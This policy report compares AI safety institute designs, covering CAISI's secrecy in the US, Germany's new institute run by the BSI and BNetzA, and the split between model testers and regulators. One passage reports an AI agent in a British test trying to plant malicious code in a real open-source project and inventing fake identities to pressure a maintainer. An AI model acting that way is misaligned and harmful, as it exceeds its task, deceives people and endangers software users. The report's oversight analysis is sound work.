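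The secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The NSA sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to notice a mistake. CAISI could be a second tester, but nothing public shows whether it sees the NSA's results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves open which organisations should do the technical work and how they should pay for it.

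CAISI has also become less open. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the three new testing agreements from its website without explanation. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. Congress began to ask why in August. The halt cannot have been complete, because in July the centre and the British institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the Chinese model trailed the leading American ones. The centre had issued new draft guidance by the end of the year. The most notable omission from its published work is its findings on American models, including whatever it learned about Fable in June.

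In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre lacked influence in June because it was far from the people who made the decisions, so moving closer might help. But an informal arrangement gives it no right to be heard, and if a report doesn't appear, the public can't tell whether it was withheld because its findings were unwelcome or is still unfinished.

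### Consolidate or add another body?

Several proposals would strengthen the centre or build something beside it, and not all of them respond to the events of 2026. The most modest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House of Representatives committee considered in late June. It would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year and give it a basis in law, which would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill would add no new body, but it would order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety.

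A second bill, the draft Great American AI Act, goes much further. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would strengthen CAISI's central role but also add a layer of private auditors. The draft has little chance in the current Congress, largely because Democrats object to how far it would override state laws.

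The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre, CAISI+, that would combine testing, research and emergency warnings. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, and would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. Much of the setup money would pay for computers secure enough to hold a developer's model without a foreign state stealing it.

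Its director would have unusual access to the top of government. By law, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could submit threat assessments to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. CAISI seems to have had test results in June 2026, but nobody was required to consider them. The plan predates that problem but addresses it more directly than any of the other proposals. As described, however, it would require officials to hear the director but not to respond. It would also give the director little protection against a president who dismisses directors after four days.

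The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a separate National AI Laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, run by an outside organisation under a long-term government contract, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The new laboratory could pay more than the civil service and hire faster. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

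The laboratory would add another body, but the division of work would be fairly clear. CAISI would coordinate standards and policy within government and oversee the laboratory, which would do the large-scale research and testing. The experts could move to the laboratory, however, and leave CAISI unable to judge their work. Similar centres have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time when a model can double its success rate on a test within weeks.

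The last proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who on 14 July called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped develop.

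Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, consider the idea workable but worry about its independence. They compare it to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose securities they rated. To avoid this, they would separate three jobs. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as safe, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the tests. They also want rules for handling classified findings to be in place before there are any. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so between them they have worked on both the classified and civilian sides of government.

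Their plan would make the results harder to buy, but it would replace one new body with several. It also leaves CAISI's role unclear, even though Hassabis's body would do much of what CAISI does now.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Yearly cost | Effect on the number of bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | $20 million | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI and private auditors | $100 million for CAISI | Adds licensed auditors |
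| CAISI+ | Enlarged CAISI | $67–155 million, plus set-up | None, and combines more tasks in one |
| National AI Laboratory | New laboratory, with CAISI overseeing it | Tens of millions to roughly $130 million | Adds one |
| Industry-funded review body | New body | Not settled | Adds one, or several in the version by Nguyen and colleagues |

Counting the new bodies each proposal would create is a poor way to judge which would reduce confusion. The first bill adds none, but the NSA, the Treasury and the White House staff could still ignore CAISI, as they did in June. The industry's plan adds at least one, but it could make the process simpler for developers if its review replaced the NSA's 30-day examination. If the government kept both, a developer might have to submit the same model twice before releasing it.

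The Federation of American Scientists suggested a smaller change in October. Research centres that already work for the Defense Department would check the NSA's assessments, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would add a second tester and public criteria without creating a new body. The security agencies would still make the final decision, so it would still matter whether they had to explain why they overruled the assessors.

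## What did Germany decide, and what was proposed instead?

The American proposals would strengthen or supplement an existing centre, while the German debate was about an institute that did not exist. The German government signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and took just over two years to act on it. In the meantime, a think tank, a group of researchers and an industry association each proposed a design. The government has not adopted any of these designs in full. It gave the work to two existing agencies and left most other decisions for a later phase.

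### Three designs for an institute

The Kira Center, a think tank that studies AI risks, published the narrowest design. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) proposed an institute with at most three aims: spotting new trends in AI early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security. It would not study AI's general effects on society or create new regulation. Testing unreleased models isn't listed as an aim, although "technical research" could include it and Fox and Leicht praise the British and American institutes for doing it.

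They considered two cheaper options and rejected both. Germany could rely on what the British and American institutes choose to tell it, but those institutes might hold back findings that mainly concern their own countries' interests. Even if they shared freely, someone in the German government would have to understand the findings and know what to do with them. The other option was to rely on the EU AI Office, which has no mandate for national security. The case against depending on partners grew stronger in 2026, when, according to CERTAIN, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Claude Mythos.

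In October 2025, seven researchers proposed a much broader institute, called DAISI. Three of them work at the AI research centre DFKI, two at the information security centre CISPA, and one each at the universities of Oxford and Freiburg. One of the seven is Kevin Baum, who called for a "roof with interfaces". Wählisch reports that the DFKI researchers also want DAISI to cover privacy, ethical questions and human control over AI, and to examine how employers, hospitals, public offices and the police use the technology.

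A remit this wide suits a forum better than a laboratory. To address the use of AI in hiring, for example, a forum can invite the authorities that already deal with employment. An institute that relied on its own testers would have to recruit specialists for every subject and would soon repeat the work of data protection authorities and other bodies. The DAISI concept is therefore easier to defend as a plan for coordination than for testing frontier models.

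In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, the industry association Bitkom, which has more than 2,300 member companies, proposed limiting the institute to research and regular reports on frontier models. The paper lists the main dangers as cyberattacks, the development of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics would stay with the bodies that already handle them.

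Bitkom gives the most detail on how to build the institute, which it wants to resemble a high-performance technology start-up inside the government. The first step would be to recruit a technical director with an international reputation, who would then assemble a founding team. The government would release money in stages, as leading specialists joined. This would protect taxpayers from paying for an empty institute, but good candidates may want a secure budget before they give up another job. Bitkom would partly address this by guaranteeing long-term funding after the first two years.

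| | Kira Center | DAISI | Bitkom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Early warning, advice and research on national security | AI's effects across society as well as safety | Research and situation reports on frontier models |
| **Host** | No ministry named | Not in CERTAIN's summary | Digital ministry |
| **Legal form** | Company owned by the federal government | Not in CERTAIN's summary | Company owned by the federal government, with a supporting law |
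| **Money** | About €60 million a year | Not in CERTAIN's summary | At least €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year |
| **Existing bodies** | Clear division of labour with BNetzA, and only technical research on safety standards | A roof with interfaces to all of them | No duplication of the BSI or BNetzA, and contributions to ISO standards |

Kira and Bitkom both based their proposed budgets on that of the British institute, which is £66 million a year according to Pralle and colleagues, or about €76 million by Bitkom's conversion. Bitkom's figure for the first two years comes to €50 million a year, which is less than Kira proposed, and its later figure is higher. Matching the British budget would not immediately produce an equivalent institute, since Britain's has been hiring since 2023 and now employs more than 250 people by Bitkom's count.

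Most of the groups that lobbied for an institute had some stake in its design. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large international technology companies, which would rather deal with a research partner than with another regulator. The German AI companies' association asked for an institute in its entry in parliament's lobby register, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). It also wanted Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems to defend against cyberattacks, which would presumably bring its members business. DFKI's head, Antonio Krüger, called for an institute in *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, and DFKI would be an obvious partner for one. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they mean that broad support for "an institute" concealed disagreement about what it should do.

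### Decision in June, opening in August

Germany's National Security Council, which is chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz and includes ministers and representatives of the security agencies, decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute would pool the state's capacity to analyse modern AI models, a task the BSI had handled until then. On 9 June the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute would follow the British model and bring together "top expertise", according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

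Germany's first step looked more like the French model. The institute began as a "virtual" organisation that used the existing resources of the BSI and BNetzA, with the BSI responsible for security and BNetzA for safety. A spokesperson for the digital ministry confirmed in early August that this core was already working, so the official opening in Berlin on 31 August mainly formalised work that had already begun. The opening had no photo call and little ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

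The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for the institute. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) repeats the official description of the institute as a "think and do tank", not a regulator. Its tasks include testing capable models, analysing their effects on security and advising the federal government. The announcement emphasised the danger of people losing control of powerful models, according to famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

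The institute's scope had already widened by then. Pralle and colleagues read the June decision as mainly about cybersecurity, but the two agencies then took on safety as well, and the digital ministry promised a second phase with more subjects and capacity. The institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities of AI, strengthen German resilience and pass security findings to companies and civil society. Germany therefore started close to what Kira and Bitkom wanted the institute to cover and promised to move some way towards DAISI.

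The institute also has to decide which models to examine. It would be simplest to cover only the general-purpose models that the EU AI Act treats as a systemic risk, but Pralle and colleagues think this would be too narrow, because a specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that a broad reading of "frontier" could overstretch the institute. The institute could address both concerns by choosing models based on the harm they could cause and leaving out specialised systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

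The overlap with the EU AI Office is easier to justify. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one with a significant impact on the Union's market. A model could be dangerous to one country without having that effect, for instance if it is good at attacking a control system that German power stations use. National security is also a responsibility of the member states. A German institute therefore has reason to study German vulnerabilities, but little reason to repeat the Office's general tests.

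### How much has Germany actually built?

The government has not said how many people will work at the institute or how much it will cost. The opening announcement gave no figures, and famesystems reports that the two ministries had not answered a question about them. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. On 27 October, eight weeks after the opening, it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to its answer to a parliamentary question. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), which reports that answer, adds that the government intends to build the institute up step by step.

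There is a good case for starting this way. The nucleus could begin within two months of the decision because it needed no new law or employer. Germany can also still choose to create a separate body, a step that Provan and Kenis expect to be hard to undo. It can learn from a year of joint work before it decides what a permanent institute needs.

But the government has not set out a date, a budget or a condition for the second phase, which a step-by-step plan would normally include. This hurts recruitment most, because a leading researcher considering a move to Berlin would want to know the employer, the salary and how long the job will last. Bitkom wanted to settle the technical director first, but famesystems and Invest in Berlin name no director in their accounts of the opening.

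The institute can build on the existing agencies. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025) describes the BSI's office on the campus of Saarland University in Saarbrücken, which opened in 2021 and had about 30 staff in November 2025. The office has one unit for the security of AI and another for assessment methods and consumer protection. Its staff have relevant experience, but the British institute has about eight times as many people, and some of the BSI staff presumably have duties unrelated to frontier models. The BSI has also been short of staff to check the federal administration's security.

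### Security for one agency, safety for the other

"Security" usually means protection against attackers, while "safety" also covers accidents and unintended behaviour. This distinction gives each agency a clear subject, but it is hard to maintain for frontier models because the same ability can matter to both safety and security.

The British institute's accident of July 2026 shows the difficulty. According to Wählisch, an AI agent with internet access tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a cyber test. It created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers. Malicious code in public software is a security problem and would fall to the BSI, while an agent that exceeds its task and deceives people is a safety problem for BNetzA. Investigators would need the same records and many of the same skills for both.

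If each agency studied its own half, Germany could end up with two partial reports. If both studied the whole incident independently, Germany would gain a second tester, but the duplicate work would strain agencies with few specialists. A joint team with one leader would probably work best for most tests. The two agencies could reserve separate assessments for the most serious findings.

The BSI and BNetzA have a discouraging record of sharing information, as their uncoordinated data on energy companies showed. A small joint institute could help because its staff would meet regularly, but only if the agencies also agreed on common records and on who leads a test. Because the agencies answer to two ministries, their disputes could also reach the ministers before anyone settled them. Bitkom had recommended a single lead ministry to prevent this, with the interior and defence ministries and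 the Chancellery involved.

### What would a state-owned company change?

Kira and Bitkom propose setting up the permanent institute as a GmbH, a limited liability company, with the federal government as its only owner. The state would still be responsible for the work but would do it through a company instead of an authority. German lawyers call this "formal privatisation" because the state keeps full ownership.

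The model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky projects that might lead to major inventions. SPRIND is a limited company (GmbH) with its own law, the SPRIND Act of 2023. According to Pralle and colleagues, such a company could offer an AI institute three advantages.

**Pay.** A private company is not bound by public-sector pay agreements as a federal authority is. But that alone would not let the institute pay more, because the *Besserstellungsverbot* bars organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The SPRIND Act lets SPRIND itself make exceptions to this rule for compelling reasons, because lawmakers wanted it to conclude hiring negotiations quickly in fields where employers compete for the same people. This competition is at least as severe in AI safety, where one payroll company reports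 that pay has risen 45% since 2023.

Public bodies normally have to spend their budget within the year, but the federal budget code allows exceptions that let an organisation manage part of its funds itself, carry them into later years and move them between approved purposes. The SPRIND Act applies this to 30% of SPRIND's annual federal funding. At Bitkom's proposed €75 million a year, the same share would free €22.5 million from the ordinary rules. This would help an institute that needs little computing power in the spring but a lot in the autumn, when three developers release new models.

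As the sole shareholder, the government would appoint the managing director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. The company's articles of association could add rules suited to the institute. Limited liability would, in principle, cap the federal government's losses.

The first two advantages come from special legislation, not from the company form. The government founded SPRIND as a GmbH in 2019, four years before the act gave it these freedoms. An AI institute that became a GmbH without a similar act would still be bound by much of a public authority's pay scale. Bitkom recognises this problem and asks for a law as well as a cabinet decision. But it wants the cabinet to found the company quickly and presents the law as an addition, so the institute might have to recruit its founding team before it could offer competitive pay.

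The freedoms may not require a GmbH. Germany has already extended the flexible budget rule to research institutions outside the universities. Britain's institute is part of a ministry and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. British law on public employment is different, so a German authority might not be able to do the same, and Pralle and colleagues leave that question open. Still, the British example suggests that Germany should compare the difficulty of passing a special law for an authority with that of passing one for a company.

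SPRIND is also an imperfect model because its work is different. It funds inventors, and a bad choice mostly wastes money. An AI safety institute would have to protect unreleased models and handle secret information about weapons and attacks. Bitkom wants the supporting law to give the proposed company access to classified material, but only in the medium term. The BSI already works with such material, which gives the virtual institute an initial advantage that a new company could lack.

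Shareholder control is the hardest of the three to judge. It keeps a public body accountable to elected ministers, who can remove a failing director. It could also let a minister tell the institute to drop an inconvenient study. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings as protection against sudden political change. The articles of association could provide some of this protection, for example by letting the shareholder set the budget and broad programme but not change results. If two ministries shared the shareholder's role, they would also need to decide which of them casts the vote.

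The present arrangement is simple because Germany has added a new name but no new agency. A company would make it more complicated and would compete with the BSI, DFKI and CISPA for specialists. Whether it would reduce confusion depends on what moves into it. If the BSI's AI units and BNetzA's safety work moved there, outsiders could find the expertise in one place, as British companies could after the NCSC absorbed other teams. If both agencies kept their own model testing, Germany would have three organisations testing models instead of two.

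### Berlin for now

The government has settled the contest over the institute's location only for the first phase. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, which has DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both the BSI and BNetzA. Its minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including rent for a time. Bavaria wanted the institute in Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag supported Dresden and Darmstadt. Bonn would have put the institute beside the BSI's headquarters.

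The government chose Berlin to keep the institute close to the ministries. Pralle and colleagues agree with the choice because advisers will have to respond at short notice and sometimes discuss classified material. Saarbrücken had a stronger claim to the technical research, since about 30 BSI staff already worked beside its research centres. A virtual institute can use both cities, with advisers in Berlin and testers in Saarbrücken.

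The second phase reopens the question of location. After the decision, Saarland's economy minister said the state would try again. Another contest could delay recruitment, because applicants would not know where they might have to live.

### A roof with few interfaces

The table lists the interfaces that Baum called for and adds the EU AI Office and foreign institutes. It compares these with what the government has announced, as reported by Pralle and colleagues, famesystems and Invest in Berlin.

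| Link with | What the government has announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The BSI and BNetzA | They form the institute and divide security and safety between them | Who leads when a test concerns both |
| Politics and administration | Two ministries are responsible, and the institute advises the government | How ministries must respond to its advice |
| EU AI Office | Technical exchange has begun | What information each side may pass on |
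| Foreign institutes | Exchange with France and Britain has begun, and Germany intends to join the international network | When Germany will join |
| Standardisation | The institute should help shape international standards | Which standards body it will work with, and how |
| German industry and civil society | A "structured transfer" of security findings | Who sends findings, to whom and how fast |
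| Research centres | No specific arrangement | How researchers can contribute tests or report dangers |
| Developers | No specific arrangement | Who signs agreements, and who may see confidential results |

The institute's strongest links are with the two agencies that form it. This reduces one danger that Bitkom warned about, because the BSI has less reason to build a rival to an institute it belongs to. But the arrangement also makes it harder for the institute to gain the confidence it needs from developers, because one of the two agencies enforces the AI Act in Germany.

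The links abroad are the most active of the remaining elements. Germany had exchanges with France, Britain and the EU AI Office before the official opening, which supports Fox and Leicht's argument that partners need someone to talk to. But the accounts of the opening mention no rules for these exchanges and no duty to respond, so they may not yet be interfaces.

The promise of a "structured transfer" to companies and civil society is the most ambitious as written, but it could mean a warning system for hospitals and power companies or only an annual report. The BSI already warns people who run computer systems, so a separate mailing list from the institute would add little. The institute could be more useful if it gave the BSI test results early enough to include in those warnings.

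The virtual institute offers researchers less than the DAISI concept did. The BSI's Saarbrücken office already aims for close exchange with universities and research centres, so personal contacts exist. But a scientist at Freiburg who discovers a dangerous ability in a model still needs an address to report it to and assurance that the right agency will read the report. The institute could provide both before its second phase.

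Developers are the most important partners the institute still lacks, because it cannot test an unreleased model without their permission. OpenAI registered its support for a German institute in *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in parliament's lobby register dated 5 August. It offered to share its experience from other countries but did not promise to hand over models. Until the government chooses a legal form for the institute, the BSI, BNetzA or one of the ministries would presumably have to sign any access agreement, which raises the same doubts about confidentiality as in France.

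## Must the institute be kept apart from regulators to gain developers' trust?

BNetzA, one of the two agencies at the core of the German institute (DE-AISI), also enforces the EU AI Act in Germany. A developer that lets the institute test an unreleased model therefore shares its secrets with an organisation that includes a regulator. Fox and Leicht argued in 2025 that an advisory institute with no regulatory role would win companies' trust more easily. The argument is plausible, but the events of 2026 only partly support it.

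### How a network regulator came to supervise AI

The AI Act takes its approach from product safety law. Companies must meet certain requirements before they sell an AI system, and national authorities can inspect it afterwards. According to the German government's bill (Bundesrat, 2026), every member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025.

A government could give this job to a new agency or an existing one. Germany chose its network regulator, BNetzA, for practical reasons. BNetzA already checked radio equipment on the market and had become the national coordinator for the EU's online platform rules in 2024. It had inspectors, engineers and lawyers, as well as nationwide authority. Kilian (2026) welcomed the choice in a statement to parliament, arguing that the AI Act needs equally close supervision everywhere.

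Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. Its implementing law, KI-MIG (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), took effect on 29 July 2026. It made BNetzA the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact for the AI Act and the central complaints office.

But BNetzA shares supervision with other authorities. It oversees AI in radio equipment and in sensitive areas such as the management of workers, critical infrastructure and education. The financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI that 25 listed kinds of financial firm use in their regulated business, and the federal states' media authorities continue to oversee the media. BNetzA (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) calls this a hybrid approach that lets companies keep the contacts they know. But in April DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce,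 called the planned structure partly opaque.

BNetzA's coordination centre helps the other authorities with complex decisions when they ask, and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in several sectors. It can also set up committees, and the Bundestag added a committee of federal and state authorities to the bill as an example. The centre can't overrule BaFin or a state authority. Its most useful power may be to forward a complaint sent to the wrong office and tell the person who made it which authority now has it.

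The rules themselves can put a coordinator at a disadvantage. BNetzA, for example, may act against a federal tax authority's AI system only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two don't agree by the deadline that BNetzA sets, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry. A ministry that wants to protect its tax office can therefore take over the case by withholding agreement until the deadline passes.

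The law handles the link between BNetzA and the BSI better. For now, the BSI must report when it suspects that a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants, breaks the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The market surveillance authority must then consider whether to act and tell the BSI the outcome. Germany's Cyber Defence Centre lacked an interface with this kind of duty to respond in the crisis exercise of 2023. But the two agencies inside DE-AISI therefore have a legal duty to exchange evidence for enforcement, which is what a nervous developer would fear.

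Britain coordinates four regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, without putting any of them at the centre. The members are Ofcom, which regulates telecoms and online safety, and the competition, data protection and financial regulators. The first three founded the forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined a year later. The forum has a small staff and a joint work plan but no power to decide a case, so each member applies its own law. In a pilot that began in 2024, companies could send one question that concerned several regulators and get a joint answer.

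The forum has only four members, few enough to run it together, in Provan and Kenis's terms. Germany has far more authorities to coordinate, including those of the federal states, so a lead organisation makes more sense there. The forum's job is also easier because Britain has no general AI law for the members to interpret consistently. For a developer, however, the bigger difference is that the British AI Security Institute, which does the testing, is not a member of the forum.

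### How a secret could reach an enforcer

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A general-purpose model is the underlying technology, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a program that marks exams. BNetzA supervises systems, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, may enforce the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

Article 88(2) connects the two levels. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, a market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over these models "where that is necessary and proportionate to assist with the fulfilment of their tasks". Pralle and colleagues see a danger for DE-AISI here, which could unfold as follows:

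1. A developer gives the institute an unreleased model and some internal safety documents, in confidence.
2. The testers get around the model's safeguards, and BNetzA's staff in the institute learn how.
3. BNetzA, as market surveillance authority, asks the Commission to examine the model.
4. The AI Office demands documents and access, and perhaps orders changes or imposes a fine.
5. The developer has foreseen all of this, so at the start it hands over less, or nothing.

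The last step can happen even if BNetzA never makes such a request, because the possibility is enough.

An amendment of July 2026 gave BNetzA another route. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems that run on their provider's own model, such as a developer's chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement by such a system can send the Office a reasoned request. The request goes through the national point of contact, which in Germany is BNetzA. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act, and it must give reasons if it won't. The Office's duty to respond is stronger than in most interfaces in this field, so developers have more reason to care what BNetzA learns.

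In practice, the danger is smaller than the five steps suggest. BNetzA can make a request under Article 88(2) only to help with its own tasks, and the Commission can decline it. A developer whose model is already on the European market also owes the AI Office much of the same information, so DE-AISI would often reveal little that the Office couldn't demand itself.

Regulators may know less about a model before its release. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubted in April whether the Act covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos at all, since it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but that is much less information than a list of the model's weaknesses. DE-AISI would therefore be asking for its most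 valuable access when an enforcer would learn the most from a leak.

Even a slightly higher risk of a fine can lead a developer to refuse to work with the institute, because it loses almost nothing by refusing. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If working with DE-AISI raised the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be €6 million, which may be more than a free test by a young institute is worth to the company.

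### What would reassure a developer?

Germany has already tried the simplest remedy, which is to give its institute no regulatory role. Pralle and colleagues report that the BSI has described DE-AISI as not designed to regulate or carry out market surveillance. But this doesn't restrict what its members do elsewhere, so an official who reads a test report at the institute could also work on enforcement at BNetzA.

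An **information barrier** would close that gap. It is a rule that stops confidential material given to an institute from reaching people with enforcement powers. In American aviation, for example, pilots have been able since 1976 to report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator had begun collecting such reports itself a year earlier but decided that a neutral body would receive more. NASA removes the names before passing on the lessons, and the regulator's own rules forbid it to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

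Germany would probably need a law to create a barrier between the institute and regulators. KI-MIG allows the supervising authorities to exchange trade secrets when strictly necessary for their tasks, and to use them in their proceedings. Its rules on cooperation don't mention DE-AISI, so it is unclear what happens to a secret that BNetzA or the BSI learned through the institute. The two agencies could promise developers not to use such secrets, but an agreement between them can't override a statute.

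KI-MIG contains a partial model. BaFin's staff may not disclose confidential facts without authorization, and the same duty binds officials who receive them. Foreign bodies may receive them only if comparable secrecy rules apply there. However, BaFin may pass the facts to any authority that needs them to apply the AI Act. A rule for DE-AISI would have to go further and forbid enforcers from using information against the company that supplied it.

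The same rule would prevent the institute from passing findings to regulators, which a hub is supposed to do. If the institute found a week before a model's release that the model gave useful help with making a nerve agent, an absolute barrier would keep the finding from the AI Office, the only European body that could restrict the model. An exception for grave and immediate danger seems unavoidable, and developers will trust the barrier more if they can read the exception before signing.

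Pralle and colleagues suggest a softer option, in which the institute would share only general findings with BNetzA and the BSI, without details that point to a particular developer. NASA can make this work because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a few frontier developers. In any month with one major release, a report that "a leading model can now take over a company network" would identify the likely candidates. The method works well for flaws in other companies' software, because the BSI can have a flaw repaired without knowing which model found it. But if the problem is in the model's own safeguards, the regulator needs the developer's name. And as long as the institute consists of the two agencies, it has nobody separate from them who could withhold the details.

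**Separate staff and premises** would make any of these promises easier to believe. Testers could work outside both agencies and agree not to join an enforcement team for a year or two after they leave. This separation has a serious drawback in a field with so few specialists. BNetzA needs people who understand frontier models to supervise the systems built on them, and it couldn't consult the separated testers. Germany would also give up much of the flexibility of a federated institute.

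For Germany, the best compromise seems to be a statutory barrier around a small group of testers, who would share general findings with everyone and report software flaws directly to the BSI. BNetzA would still know less about frontier models than the testers working nearby.

### The EU AI Office as tester and enforcer

The European Union, by contrast, gave one body both jobs. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require corrections. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model.

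The European Commission's *Article 92* sets conditions on the Office's power to test models. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate a model if a company's documents don't settle whether the company complies with the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may request access through a programming interface or ask for the source code, and it may appoint outside experts. The request must include the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Before requesting access, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company about the company's own tests.

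The Office prefers to talk first. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where dialogue falls short. A developer's daily dealings with the Office may look much like its dealings with an institute that has no powers, except that both sides know the Office can use its formal powers if dialogue fails.

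Access to Mythos in 2026 comes closest to a test of the two designs. The British institute, which has no enforcement powers, examined the model early. The Decoder reported that Germany's BSI talked to Anthropic and learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The EU's AI Office had four or five meetings with the company, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, but the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that the talks had not led to access.

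Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to the Commission in May to demand access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At the end of the month Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export controls then delayed this, and on 1 July the Commission said the offer had not yet led to access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version.

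| Body | Can it punish the developer under the AI Act? | Model | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | No | Claude Mythos Preview | Tested it early, by agreement |
| BSI | No, but it has powers in information security | Claude Mythos Preview | Talks, but no test by the spring |
| EU AI Office | Yes, since August | Claude Mythos Preview | Talks, but no access by May |
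| ENISA | No | Claude Mythos 5 | Offer in June, testing by September |
| ENISA | No | GPT-6 Astra | Access about a week after release |

Separation from enforcement can't fully explain which agencies developers give access to their models. The table offers some support for keeping testers apart from enforcers, since the AI Office is the only full enforcer in it and got no access. But another company kept ENISA waiting for months, even though ENISA is an advisory agency that can't punish developers. OpenAI, by contrast, approached the enforcer of its own accord. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model with strong cyber abilities.

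Bitkom instead argues that companies give the British institute access to their unreleased models because its research is excellent and they benefit from its skill. That fits the institute's three years of cyber testing, which neither ENISA nor the BSI could match. If Bitkom is right, even complete separation from regulators would do little to help an institute whose testers can't tell developers anything new.

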